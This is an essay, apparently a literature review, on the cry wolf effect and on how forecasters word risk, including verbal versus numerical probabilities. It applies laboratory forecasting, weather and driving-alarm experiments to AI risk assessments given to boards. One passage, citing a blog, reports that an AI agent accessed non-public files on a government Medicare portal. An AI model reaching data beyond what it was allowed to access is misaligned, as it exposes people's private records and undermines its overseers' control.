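The cry wolf effect only partly explains why recommendations did worse with siren forecasts. Another version of the analysis included a fixed difference between the groups, which applies from the first round whatever mistakes follow. On the log-odds scale, students with recommendations alone were less inclined to take the siren action by about 1.5 at the low cost and about 0.9 at the high cost. By the middle of a session, their greater sensitivity to mistakes had added only about 0.6. A likely reason for the fixed difference is that "take the cost" looks the same whether the chance of a loss is 76% or 99%. A student who sees only the advice has to treat every case as an average one, even when seeing a 99% chance would leave little reason to hesitate.

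### Explaining where the advice came from

People might forgive a mistaken recommendation more easily if they knew how the adviser had arrived at it. Bolton and Katok tested this in a second study with 118 students at a Texas university, all of whom faced the 75-token cost. Every student received recommendations, and half also saw the probabilities. Within each half, one group read that the software multiplied the probability of a loss by 100 tokens and advised paying if the result was more than the cost.

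The explanation did not significantly change how often students chose correctly, with or without the probabilities. Adding the probabilities did change it, in the same direction as before. Students obeyed siren forecasts more often and status quo forecasts somewhat less often.

The explanation slightly reduced the cry wolf effect. The next table shows how much the log-odds of obeying a siren forecast fell after each mistaken forecast.

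| What the student received | Fall per mistaken forecast |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.093 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.056 |
| Recommendation and probability | 0.034 |
| Recommendation, probability and explanation | 0.055 |

The probability and the explanation each helped when added alone. The probability helped more, although the evidence for that ranking is weak. Students who had the probability did no better when they also got the explanation. Bolton and Katok conclude that there is little evidence that explaining the method can replace stating the risk. With groups of about 30, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the explanation, but there is also reason to expect little benefit, because the explanation gave students the general rule without showing them whether a particular round's advice was a close call. A board is in much the same position when an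 AI risk report describes its test methods at length and recommends delay without saying how likely the harm is.

Telling students at the start that the advice could be wrong didn't prevent the cry wolf effect either. They were told this once, in general terms, and weren't told how many mistakes to expect. An evaluator who told her readers beforehand that most of her warnings would prove unnecessary would give them more information than these students had, but neither study tested this.

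### Which mistakes counted as false alarms

Bolton and Katok call every mistaken forecast a false alarm, including misses. *Cry-wolf syndrome in recommendation*, by Li, Li and Liang, later used a similarly broad definition in a model of a manufacturer planning its capacity. The broad definition makes a large difference in this laboratory game. Assuming evenly spread probabilities again, a typical session would have looked like this.

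| | Cost 75 | Cost 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What a siren forecast meant | A warning: pay for protection | An all-clear: take the risk |
| Siren forecasts | 25 | 25 |
| Mistaken siren forecasts | 3 false alarms | 3 misses |
| Mistaken status quo forecasts | 28 misses | 28 false alarms |

At the high cost, about 28 of the 31 mistaken forecasts were misses, in which the forecast had favoured taking the risk and a loss followed. About 3 of the 25 warnings were false alarms in the ordinary sense. It would be odd if the misses were the main reason students became less willing to buy protection, since those were losses they had suffered without it. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, varied the two kinds of error separately and found that people who had seen more misses offered more for protection after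 a warning. In Bolton and Katok's game, the three or so false alarms may have had a large effect and the misses little. Their analysis gives every mistake the same weight, so it can't show whether this happened.

When the cost of protection was low, most mistakes were false alarms, but the siren forecast was an all-clear. Students who had seen many mistakes were more likely to keep paying for protection when the forecast favoured taking the risk. This cry wolf effect was the opposite of the one in Aesop's fable, where the villagers stopped protecting their sheep.

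Both halves of the game have counterparts in AI. A hospital that already relies on an appointments agent will keep using it unless somebody gives it a reason to stop, so a warning to switch the agent off corresponds to a siren forecast at the high cost. A benefits office that keeps every agent away from its records until an evaluator approves one is cautious by default, so the evaluator's approval corresponds to a siren forecast at the low cost. The game suggests that both organizations need a probability when they are advised to change what they already do, even if the advice is reassuring. Students acted on 94% of all-clears given as probabilities but only 68% of those given as recommendations.

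Neither half gives much support to the narrower claim that people stop listening to AI warnings when no disaster follows. That claim is about a long run of false warnings, which no student in the game experienced.

### Where AI warnings differ from the game

The software that advised the students had nothing to gain from their choices, and its probabilities were exactly right. AI developers, however, give advice that affects their own business. When technology executives warned in September 2026 that their systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. According to Mint's *AI race*, an opinion column, Anthropic has also warned investors of existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* responds to such suspicions by arguing that experts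 outside the companies are just as worried, and that the executives held the same fears before they had companies to promote. Even if that is right, a board member who reads a developer's estimate has to consider the developer's motives, which the students did not have to do with the software.

Suspicion of this kind could weaken the effect of probabilities as well as recommendations. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a platform that gives a customer probabilities that need not match the truth. The customer responds less to them when the platform faces little penalty for inaccuracy. Forecasters with no stake in the decision can also distort their reports. In an experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022), people reporting private information wanted to appear well informed, and misreporting was widespread even where honesty could have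 served them. The 88% compliance with honest probabilities may therefore be higher than an AI company could expect. The game offers no evidence on whether distrust would harm probabilities or recommendations more.

The students also knew exactly how much protection cost and how much they could lose. Readers who are unsure of their own costs, such as the benefits office, may need a recommendation more than the students did. But the software calculated each recommendation from the student's own costs. An AI evaluator who writes for thousands of customers can't do that, and Bolton and Katok set the problem aside. A recommendation aimed at a whole group can fall short even if its designers have planned for differences within the group. In *For the 'Greater Good'*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) tested a recommendation policy they had designed to maximise the group's welfare. Their online experiment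 included 2,600 people who were unsure how much they would personally benefit from each option. The policy did no better than giving everyone full information.

Feedback in the game was immediate and complete. A student who paid for protection still saw whether a loss would have occurred, so after 100 rounds she had 100 results to judge the forecasts by. A hospital that switches off an agent never learns whether the agent would have failed. If it leaves the agent running, it may hear of a failure late or not at all. AI Central's blog post *Profitable Panic* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. A 45-minute game with instant results can't show whether a cry wolf effect would take years to develop on such sparse evidence or grow quickly out of rumour.

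The forecasts also did not change the outcomes in the game, because the software drew each outcome independently of what the student did. By contrast, a real warning that leads a company to fix its model makes the predicted harm less likely. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that when a policymaker's response will change the outcome and the forecaster is unsure what that response will be, even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy may do best by giving a biased figure. A reader who later compares such forecasts with events could mistake a sensible adjustment for incompetence.

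The game differs most from AI risk in how common losses were. They happened in half of all rounds, and a high-cost student received a warning only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. Serious AI failures are much rarer, and a 2% chance of one can justify a warning. If the 25 warnings in a session had each carried a 2% chance of a loss, about 60% of students would have finished without seeing any come true. They would also have had to act on a number low enough to sound reassuring. The high compliance with probabilities came from students who saw figures such as 80% or 95%, so it is not evidence of how a board will respond to 3%.

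Some evidence from rarer events is consistent with the game's results, at least on recommendations. The conference abstract *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* describes a task in which harmful weather was unlikely. Participants given recommendations did no better than those given a forecast with no statement of uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates improved decisions, and adding recommendations did not improve them further. The result supports giving numbers for unlikely events, but it comes from weather, where people have a lifetime of experience with forecasts.

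The sums at stake in Bolton and Katok's game were tiny. A loss cost the student 10 cents. Obeying a siren forecast instead of ignoring it earned little more than a cent on average, again assuming evenly spread probabilities. Over the whole session, a student who followed every forecast could expect to earn only about 31 cents more than one who always took the status quo action. Some students may have decided that the forecasts weren't worth much thought, and those who saw only recommendations had no number showing when a forecast was nearly certain.

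Higher stakes might not have changed the results much. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that people often get wrong, including one that tests whether people neglect how common an event is. The highest payments were 100 times the standard level and exceeded a month's income. Students took 40% longer to answer for these payments but did only slightly better or no better. However, none of the problems involved repeated warnings, and the students stood to gain money, whereas an official who ignores a correct warning could lose her job.

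Each student in the game also decided alone, without having to persuade colleagues, compete with a rival or justify the decision afterwards. On a company's board, a member who understands the probability can explain it to the others, or one who wants the product released can talk them out of acting on it. Roulston and colleagues describe experiments on students as a first step before tests on other groups and on the people who use the forecasts. Bolton and Katok did a little of this by testing students at two different universities. Those at the first, in the rural north-east of the United States, were mostly undergraduates, while those in Texas were mostly graduate students from abroad. The two groups responded to the same messages in much the same way. Most of the students at both universities were studying business or engineering, so they were probably more at ease with percentages than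 many legislators are.

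## Experiments that vary how often warnings prove false

To measure a cry wolf effect directly, researchers have to control how many false alarms people receive. Bolton and Katok's game did not control this, because the software drew forecasts the same way for every student. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave groups of students the same weather but gave more cautious advice to some groups, so that some received many more false alarms.

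### Salting roads at four thresholds

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes in full an experiment in which students managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, a cost-loss ratio of 0.2. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and a control group saw nothing else. The other students also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. At each threshold, some students saw the chance of freezing as well. LeClerc analysed data from 354 students, about 40 in each of the eight groups with advice.

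The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The table shows what each version of the program got right and wrong, and what a student would have spent by always following its advice.

| Threshold for advising salt | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Share of recommendations that were false | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
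| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

LeClerc measured compliance by comparing students' choices with those of a control group, who received no advice from the program but sometimes chose what it would have advised. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference. Students with 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations scored 1.05, and those with 29 in 45 scored 1.16. The first group also trusted the forecasts less (2.3 against 2.6 on a six-point scale) and made choices with a higher expected cost ($1,056 a night against $1,019). The gaps in compliance and cost are each about half a standard deviation, and the gap in trust is about a third of one. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate and knew of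 no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry wolf effect in decisions about weather.

False alarms may not be the whole explanation, because the program with the 10% threshold also gave worse advice. On a night with a 15% chance of freezing, it recommended spending $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $750. Students were right to ignore this advice, regardless of how they felt about earlier false alarms.

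The experiment also tested whether warning less often keeps people listening, a remedy that Roulston and Smith had examined theoretically. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 of the 29 false alarms but made no significant difference to compliance, trust or cost among students who saw only the advice. At 40%, the program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and the compliance score fell to about 1, which means the advice no longer influenced these students. They still rated their trust as highly as any other group did, so an evaluator who surveyed them only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the threshold was working well.

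Adding the probability to the advice helped much more. At the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 (about 0.6 standard deviations) and cut the expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991 (about 0.9 standard deviations). Trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8, just short of statistical significance. Students with no advice had an expected cost of $1,084, and always following the advice would have reduced it to $920. Advice alone therefore achieved about a fifth of the possible saving, while advice with a probability achieved more than half.

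In an earlier version of the task, 25 of the program's 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed its advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. They could have seen at most three false alarms by then, so a long run of false alarms can't explain why they gave up. Some students may never have intended to let a program decide for them.

### Larger errors and low probabilities

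In a related experiment published in 2012, Joslyn and LeClerc varied how far the temperature forecasts missed. LeClerc reports that larger errors led to worse decisions, but less so among students who also saw the chance of freezing. Those students also trusted the forecasts more. Seeing the chance of freezing probably helped because a night at 35°F looks like a mistake after a forecast of 32°F, but is unsurprising after a forecast that gave a 40% chance of freezing. When the large errors came first, trust did not recover once the forecasts improved.

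Probabilities had one clear disadvantage on nights when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, which made salting just worthwhile. On those nights, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because they took a figure near 20% to mean they didn't need to act. In a later experiment, LeClerc found that adding explicit advice to the probability led to better choices on such nights. Most warnings about catastrophic AI failures would involve probabilities much lower than 20%, which is a reason to give a board both the number and a recommendation.

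The same laboratory found a similar pattern with tornadoes. The US National Weather Service draws a boundary around the area it is warning but doesn't show which places inside it are more likely to be hit. Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) added these probabilities in two experiments, reported in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*. People who saw them understood the danger better and trusted the warning more. But when the boundary marked a 10% chance of a tornado, they made fewer correct sheltering decisions where the chance was low and more where it was high. Overall, their decisions were no better than those of people given the ordinary warning.

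Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, had more favourable results for probabilities in a task where the forecast kept changing. They showed 489 students 40 imaginary storms, each with seven updates. Students lost 303 points if they sheltered at the first update and 1,500 if a tornado caught them in the open. Those who saw percentages understood the risk best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. Those who saw the usual "watch" and "warning" labels did less well. Students who saw colours that stood for levels of likelihood trusted the forecasts least and overestimated the risk most, and they often took the colours to show how strong the tornado would be.

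The two tornado studies support using probabilities, but neither varied the share of false alarms, so they can't show whether probabilities help a source stay credible when it has often been wrong. Most of the students in Gulacsik and colleagues' experiment lived in Washington State, where tornadoes are rare, and had no habitual responses to unlearn.

### False alarms and misses tested separately

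When LeClerc and Joslyn raised the threshold, false alarms fell but misses rose. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues varied the two separately, giving some people extra false alarms and others extra misses. Their 2,000 participants in the United Kingdom each made decisions online for ten imaginary seasons. Without protection, they would lose all 500 of their points, worth £5, in an extreme season. Before each season, participants saw the stated chance of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and said how much they would pay for full protection. The computer later picked one season for payment and set the price at random, so nobody could gain by understating what protection was worth to them.

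For nine seasons, a third of the participants had mostly accurate forecasts, with false alarms in 13% of seasons and misses in another 13%. A second group had false alarms in 48% of seasons, and a third group had misses in 47%. In the tenth season all the forecasts were accurate, so any difference between the groups came from their earlier experience. The table gives the average offer for protection in that season.

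| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms lowered offers after a warning by 25 points, or 0.20 standard deviations, and did not change offers when there was no warning. Misses raised offers by 0.23 standard deviations without a warning and by 0.15 with one. People who had experienced many misses seem to have concluded that the forecasts generally understated the danger, so they offered more even after a warning.

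The cry wolf effect was small but lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three, whereas recent misses had more influence than early ones. The stated probability mattered more than the history of errors. Even after many false alarms, people offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance. After a warning, people who had seen many misses adjusted their offers less to the stated probability, so they were more likely to overpay when the risk was only moderate.

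In the group with many false alarms, the warnings gave an average chance of about 70%, but an extreme season followed only about 42% of them. The forecasts were badly calibrated, so these participants had good reason to be sceptical, yet those who had noticed lowered their offers by only 8%. If anything, they were slow to discount a poor forecaster, perhaps because each had seen only seven or eight warnings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people unfairly punish an honest forecaster for false alarms.

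### Alarms from machines

Engineers and psychologists have studied false alarms in cockpits, factories and cars for decades. Their experiments separate two ways of using an alarm: compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means doing nothing while it is silent. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) take this distinction from Meyer's earlier work. A hospital relies on an evaluator if it stops its own checks because she has raised no concern. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less.

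Researchers have not settled whether false alarms also reduce reliance, which is people's tendency to assume they are safe when there is no warning. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite one experiment on machine alarms in which false alarms reduced reliance and another in which they did not. Their own participants behaved normally when there was no warning. If that holds for AI, people would still take an evaluator's silence as a sign of safety even after she had raised many false alarms. This could be dangerous if she were silent only because she had not tested the system.

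Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students in Tel Aviv sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. They designed the task so that a student working alone would be right about 80% of the time. A program then suggested an answer, which was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% for the others. Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance by calculating how far the program's signals shifted the length at which students judged a product faulty.

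Students used the better program too little, trusting it only about as much as themselves even though it was more accurate. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in it and improved their results. Students also followed the weaker program, which was less accurate than they were, and feedback did not stop them. A board with its own technical staff could likewise trust a good outside evaluator too little or follow a poor one, and it rarely gets the feedback that corrected the students' underuse of the better program.

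The most discouraging result for unreliable warnings comes from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026). In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam videos that all contained a hazard. Beeps helped them locate it sooner, by roughly 400 milliseconds when the beep came early. The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, included videos without a hazard, so some beeps were false alarms. For one group 80 of 100 beeps were correct, and for the other 50 of 100. The beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

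The two experiments differed in more than the number of false alarms, so they do not establish that 20 in 100 are enough to make a warning useless. Every video in the first contained a hazard, compared with half in the second, and Song and Wolfe acknowledge that this could have changed how drivers used the beeps. The drivers were also attentive and located about 93% of hazards correctly, which left little room for a warning to help. Such a warning might still help a distracted driver, or a hospital manager who is not looking for faults in her appointments agent.

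False alarms in cars seem to do less damage when they have a plausible cause. Song and Wolfe cite studies in which drivers stayed more willing to comply if they could see why the alarm had sounded, for instance because a car ahead had braked and then sped up. Bolton and Katok's students gained little from an explanation of how the software calculated its advice, but that is different from explaining a particular false alarm. An evaluator who warned about a fault that engineers then found and fixed can show why nothing happened.

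The other feature is a graded alarm, which has several levels instead of one. Song and Wolfe describe a 2004 simulator study by Lee, Hoffman and Hayes in which drivers trusted graded alerts more than single-stage ones and made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings. The drivers were distracted and the hazard was always a braking car, so the result may not extend to harder judgements. The alerts also showed urgency, which combines likelihood with the time left to act. Students in a study by Gulacsik and colleagues confused likelihood with severity when they saw colours, and readers could make the same mistake with an AI evaluator's "amber".

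### How large the cry wolf effect is

The experiments disagree about the size of the effect. The gap in compliance between LeClerc and Joslyn's two most heavily warned groups was about half a standard deviation, but some of it may reflect worse advice. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with a much larger sample and a cleaner design, though their participants always saw probabilities, which may have softened the effect. Song and Wolfe found no difference between drivers with 20 false beeps in 100 and drivers with 50, because neither group benefited from the beeps.

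Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms, whatever the false alarm rate, and then stop listening. They take the idea from *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz on threats that are announced and then cancelled. This limit would explain why the drivers in their study ignored the beeps, while drivers in some simulator studies, who had eight false alarms or fewer, complied at similar rates whether false alarms were common or rare.

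Other evidence suggests that the first false alarm weakens people's response more than later ones do. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received alerts telling them to move over for an approaching emergency vehicle. Those who had already received a false alert moved over more slowly than those who had received only true ones, but two false alerts slowed drivers no more than one did. If confidence usually falls this early, experiments that compare many false alarms with slightly fewer will find little difference, because all the participants will already have lost some confidence. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, the share of false alarms was at least 53% in every group.

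Like Bolton and Katok's game, these experiments used frequent losses and quick feedback, which limits what they can show about AI risk. The roads froze on 30% of nights, and half of the seasons and half of the videos in the second driving experiment were dangerous. Even with the most cautious road-salting program, almost a third of the warnings were correct. A board that received one assessment a year would take 38 years to see as many false alarms as LeClerc and Joslyn's most heavily warned students saw in one session.

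## Experiments on words, numbers and expressed uncertainty

A board that reads one risk assessment a year has almost no track record for judging the evaluator, so it has to rely largely on her wording. Two phrases can express the same probability but suggest different decisions. "There is a small chance that the agent will delete the records" draws attention to the deletion, while "the agent is unlikely to delete the records" draws attention to the records staying safe. Psychologists call this property directionality, which is positive if a phrase draws attention to the event happening and negative if it draws attention to the event not happening.

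Whether a phrase points towards or away from an event is separate from the probability it conveys. "Not entirely certain" conveys a high probability but points away from the event. Percentages mostly point towards the event they describe, though Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, argue that low ones are ambiguous. A 20% chance of a big profit can sound like encouragement or a warning, depending on how often the listener thinks such profits occur. Direction also suggests what to do, even when no advice is given. A manager who hears of "a small chance of a leak" may ask about precautions, while one who hears that a leak is "unlikely" may move to the next item.

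People can also take a negative phrase to mean that the event won't happen at all. In one common test, researchers show people a chart of possible outcomes and ask them to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) reports that people tend to pick a distance beyond anything on the chart, which amounts to a probability of zero. They don't do this with percentages. Adding the number after the word, as in "unlikely (20%)", doesn't eliminate the tendency, but putting the number first nearly does.

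### When an unlikely event happens

Jenkins and colleagues tested how a forecaster's credibility changes when an event she called unlikely occurs. In the first of three online experiments, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist told them that the lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 km, that it had a "20% likelihood" of doing so, or both, in either order. They rated her knowledge and how far they trusted her to give complete and unbiased information, then rated her again after learning that the lava had gone past 3.5 km.

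The format made no reliable difference to the first ratings. After the lava arrived, the forecaster lost credibility in every group, most when she had said "unlikely" and least when she had given only the number. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" also did significantly worse than the number alone. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the format accounted for about 8% of the variation in lost credibility and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been.

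The second experiment, with 243 people and stories about a flood and a forest fire, gave almost the same result (9% and 23%). A range of "10–30%" protected the forecaster's credibility as well as "20%" did. In the third, with 246 people, neither a wide nor a narrow range differed significantly from the single figure. An evaluator who thinks "3%" is too precise can therefore probably give a range without harming her credibility.

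People's opinions of the forecaster had little effect on their decisions. When the volcanologist made the same forecast two years later in the story, the format she used had no significant effect on whether people wanted to evacuate the city. Format also had no overall effect on how much people would pay for insurance against the flood or fire. In the volcano story, many said it was better to be safe than sorry, which was an easy choice because they weren't paying for the evacuation. A customer who has to pay for switching off an AI system might care more about who is advising her.

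All of these forecasts were misses. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same three researchers had tested the corresponding false alarm, in which a "likely" event fails to happen, and the format made no difference. So numbers protected forecasters after a failed reassurance, but they have not been shown to do so after a confident warning about something that did not happen.

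### When the forecast proves right

Numbers might do better simply because people prefer them, or because "unlikely" suggests so strongly that the event won't happen that the forecaster looks foolish when it does. Collins and Mandel noted that these explanations imply different results for forecasts that prove right. If the second is correct, a forecaster who said "unlikely" should gain credibility when the event doesn't happen.

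Collins and Mandel ran two online experiments, with 258 and 601 adults in Canada and the United States. A financial adviser told each participant that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or put the chance at about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants imagined acting on the forecast and learned how the stock had performed. They then rated the forecast's accuracy, the adviser's share of the blame or credit, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. The researchers combined the three ratings into a credibility score. The table gives the differences between the verbal and numerical forecasts in standard deviations.

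| Forecast and outcome | More credible format | Gap, first experiment | Gap, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance, and the stock rose | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low chance, and the stock fell | Word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High chance, whatever happened | No significant difference | – | – |

In the second experiment, participants also rated the message before they knew the outcome. They thought the numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than they conveyed any recommendation, while the words tended to convey a recommendation more clearly than the probability. At the low probability, "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than "about a 25% chance" did, by 0.64 standard deviations, even though the adviser had recommended nothing. Credibility depended heavily on whether this implied advice turned out to be right. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for that, the closeness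 of the stated probability to the outcome no longer affected credibility.

These results suggest that readers may not reward good calibration, and they give forecasters a reason to prefer words to numbers. Suppose that the events an adviser calls unlikely happen a quarter of the time. Based on the second experiment, saying "unlikely" instead of "25%" would raise her rating by 0.46 standard deviations in three cases out of four and lower it by 0.80 in the fourth, an average gain of about 0.15. For a harm with a 1% chance, her rating would benefit 99 times in 100. This estimate is rough, because participants rated one forecast each and a disaster would surely hurt an adviser's rating more than a missed investment. Even so, an AI developer could benefit from using verbal risk levels for years and lose credibility only after a serious failure.

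This finding is harder to apply to AI because the adviser was forecasting a profit, so "unlikely" implied that the listener should hold back. When the event is a harm, "unlikely" implies that she can go ahead. Jenkins and colleagues used harms and found the same advantage for numbers after a wrong forecast, but neither team tested an unlikely harm that did not occur, which is the usual outcome for AI. Collins and Mandel also tested only two verbal probabilities, "likely" and "unlikely". In a more direct test, described in a conference poster (Jenkins, 2018), people judged forecasts less correct when the phrase had pointed away from what happened.

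### "Very low" and "cannot rule out"

An evaluator could honestly describe a 2% chance of serious harm with either of two phrases common in AI risk assessments. "The risk of serious harm is very low" draws attention away from the harm and suggests that the system is ready to use, while "We cannot rule out serious harm" draws attention to it and suggests precautions.

None of these experiments tested the two phrases, but directionality suggests how each would affect an evaluator's credibility. An evaluator who writes "very low" would gain a little credibility with each accident-free year and lose a lot after an accident. One who writes "cannot rule out" would seem prescient after an accident and alarmist after several years without one. "Cannot rule out" also sets no upper limit, since it is true whether the probability is 2% or 90%, and a nervous reader can assume the probability is high.

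The word "risk" might soften the direction of "very low risk", because it refers to the harm that "very low" plays down. A reviewer of Collins and Mandel's paper raised a similar doubt about "chance" in "a 25% chance". Collins and Mandel replied that such nouns are probably neutral and that the modifier sets the direction, but they left this for others to test.

They advise separating forecasts from recommendations, giving the forecast as a number and stating the recommendation openly, with reasons. They had intelligence agencies in mind, where an analyst who writes "unlikely" can steer a minister towards a policy and later deny having recommended anything. Similarly, an AI developer with a product to sell can suggest going ahead by calling a risk "very low", without having to defend that advice. An evaluator who wants a release delayed can also recommend the delay openly instead of hinting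 at it.

### How many probabilities one word can cover

Collins and Mandel asked the participants who had read a word to turn it into a percentage. Earlier reviews of such translations put "unlikely" at about 20% and "likely" at about 70%. Collins and Mandel's participants averaged 48% and 63%, a gap of only 15 points. The answers for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 27 points, so some people must have put it well above 50%. Perhaps they gave the chance that the stock would *not* rise.

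Collins and Mandel couldn't explain the result, but they suggest that context may have played a part. Many earlier studies asked about words on their own, while participants in this study read them in a story. They cite other studies that also found that context pulled average translations towards the middle, including one by Budescu and colleagues (2014) on how readers around the world interpret the probability statements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Jenkins and colleagues cite related work by Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, which found that interpretations vary more for negative phrases than for positive ones. This makes it harder to reassure people, because the natural phrases for a small risk are negative.

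If readers interpret probability words as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, then switching to numbers should make small risks seem smaller and large risks seem larger. Jenkins and colleagues describe two experiments consistent with this. In one, people were more willing to take a medicine when they saw the probabilities of its side effects, all 14% or less, as numbers instead of words. In the other, more people recommended evacuating from a volcano when they saw probability ranges such as 73–83% instead of words. A board told "2%" may therefore worry less than one told "unlikely". That is an improvement if the board's cost-loss ratio is 10%, but dangerous if the ratio is 1%.

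A board may also get its summary from a language model. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose one phrase for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers. But their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, so a stronger phrase could go with a lower probability. The models did worse on certainty than on likelihood, and giving them the summary statistics didn't solve the problem. Most were small models, so the best current ones may do better, but the board should still ask for the original figure.

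### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Evaluators sometimes avoid stating uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether this fear is justified in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event and made their own forecasts, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said one outcome was "more likely" than another.

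The difference is between doubting oneself ("We're not sure whether this model is dangerous") and describing an uncertain world ("We put the chance of a serious failure at 2% to 6%"). Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception, where participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". But when participants chose between advisers directly, most were inclined towards the one who included uncertainty.

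Stated uncertainty may even make advice more persuasive. In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one, participants chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. They may have seen the interval as a sign of care, and may also have liked that it makes a forecast harder to prove wrong.

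The wider literature is slightly less encouraging. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (Recchia, Moser and Freeman, 2024) reviewed earlier research before reporting trials of an online tool for cancer patients. The earlier studies often found that giving ranges and caveats had no effect on how honest or credible the source seemed. In one, 66% of participants thought a source more honest for discussing uncertainty. Trust fell in some cases where the uncertainty was very large or the source described its evidence as poor. An assessment of a new AI system may well have to report both very large uncertainty and poor evidence.

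Admitting doubt can also make a source seem both more honest and less competent. Recchia and colleagues report a suggestion by van der Bles and colleagues that a source known for competence but not for goodwill might gain a reputation for goodwill by admitting doubt, without seeming much less competent. Large AI developers could be in that position, since few readers doubt that these companies understand their own models, but many doubt their motives. This is speculation, and an unknown auditor with no reputation for competence might fare worse.

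The wording may matter less than who is speaking. The same review describes general trust in institutions as a powerful predictor of how much a person trusts a particular source. A legislator who already distrusts technology companies is unlikely to change his mind because a system card gives an estimate as a range.

False certainty also causes problems, which tend to appear later. Charlotte Dries, a researcher who studied how scientists communicate uncertainty, says in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that scientific claims during the pandemic often left out uncertainties. When the evidence and guidance changed, people didn't understand why and grew irritated. Her team found that explaining uncertainty did not appear to harm trust. The same problem can arise with AI assessments, because a new test can overturn a finding within months.

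An evaluator can also say how good her evidence is. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2021), Padilla, Powell and colleagues showed people charts of how cold a night was likely to get, in a task based on decisions about sending aid to alpaca farmers in Peru. Some people also saw how confident the forecaster was. These participants used both kinds of information, and chose more cautiously when the forecaster's confidence was low or the chart showed a wider spread of temperatures. Padilla and colleagues recommend giving both where possible. However, this can lead to double counting. If an evaluator has already raised her estimate from 1% to 3% because the tests were limited, a board that reads "3%, low confidence" may add a second safety margin for the same weakness.

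### Risk messages about health chatbots

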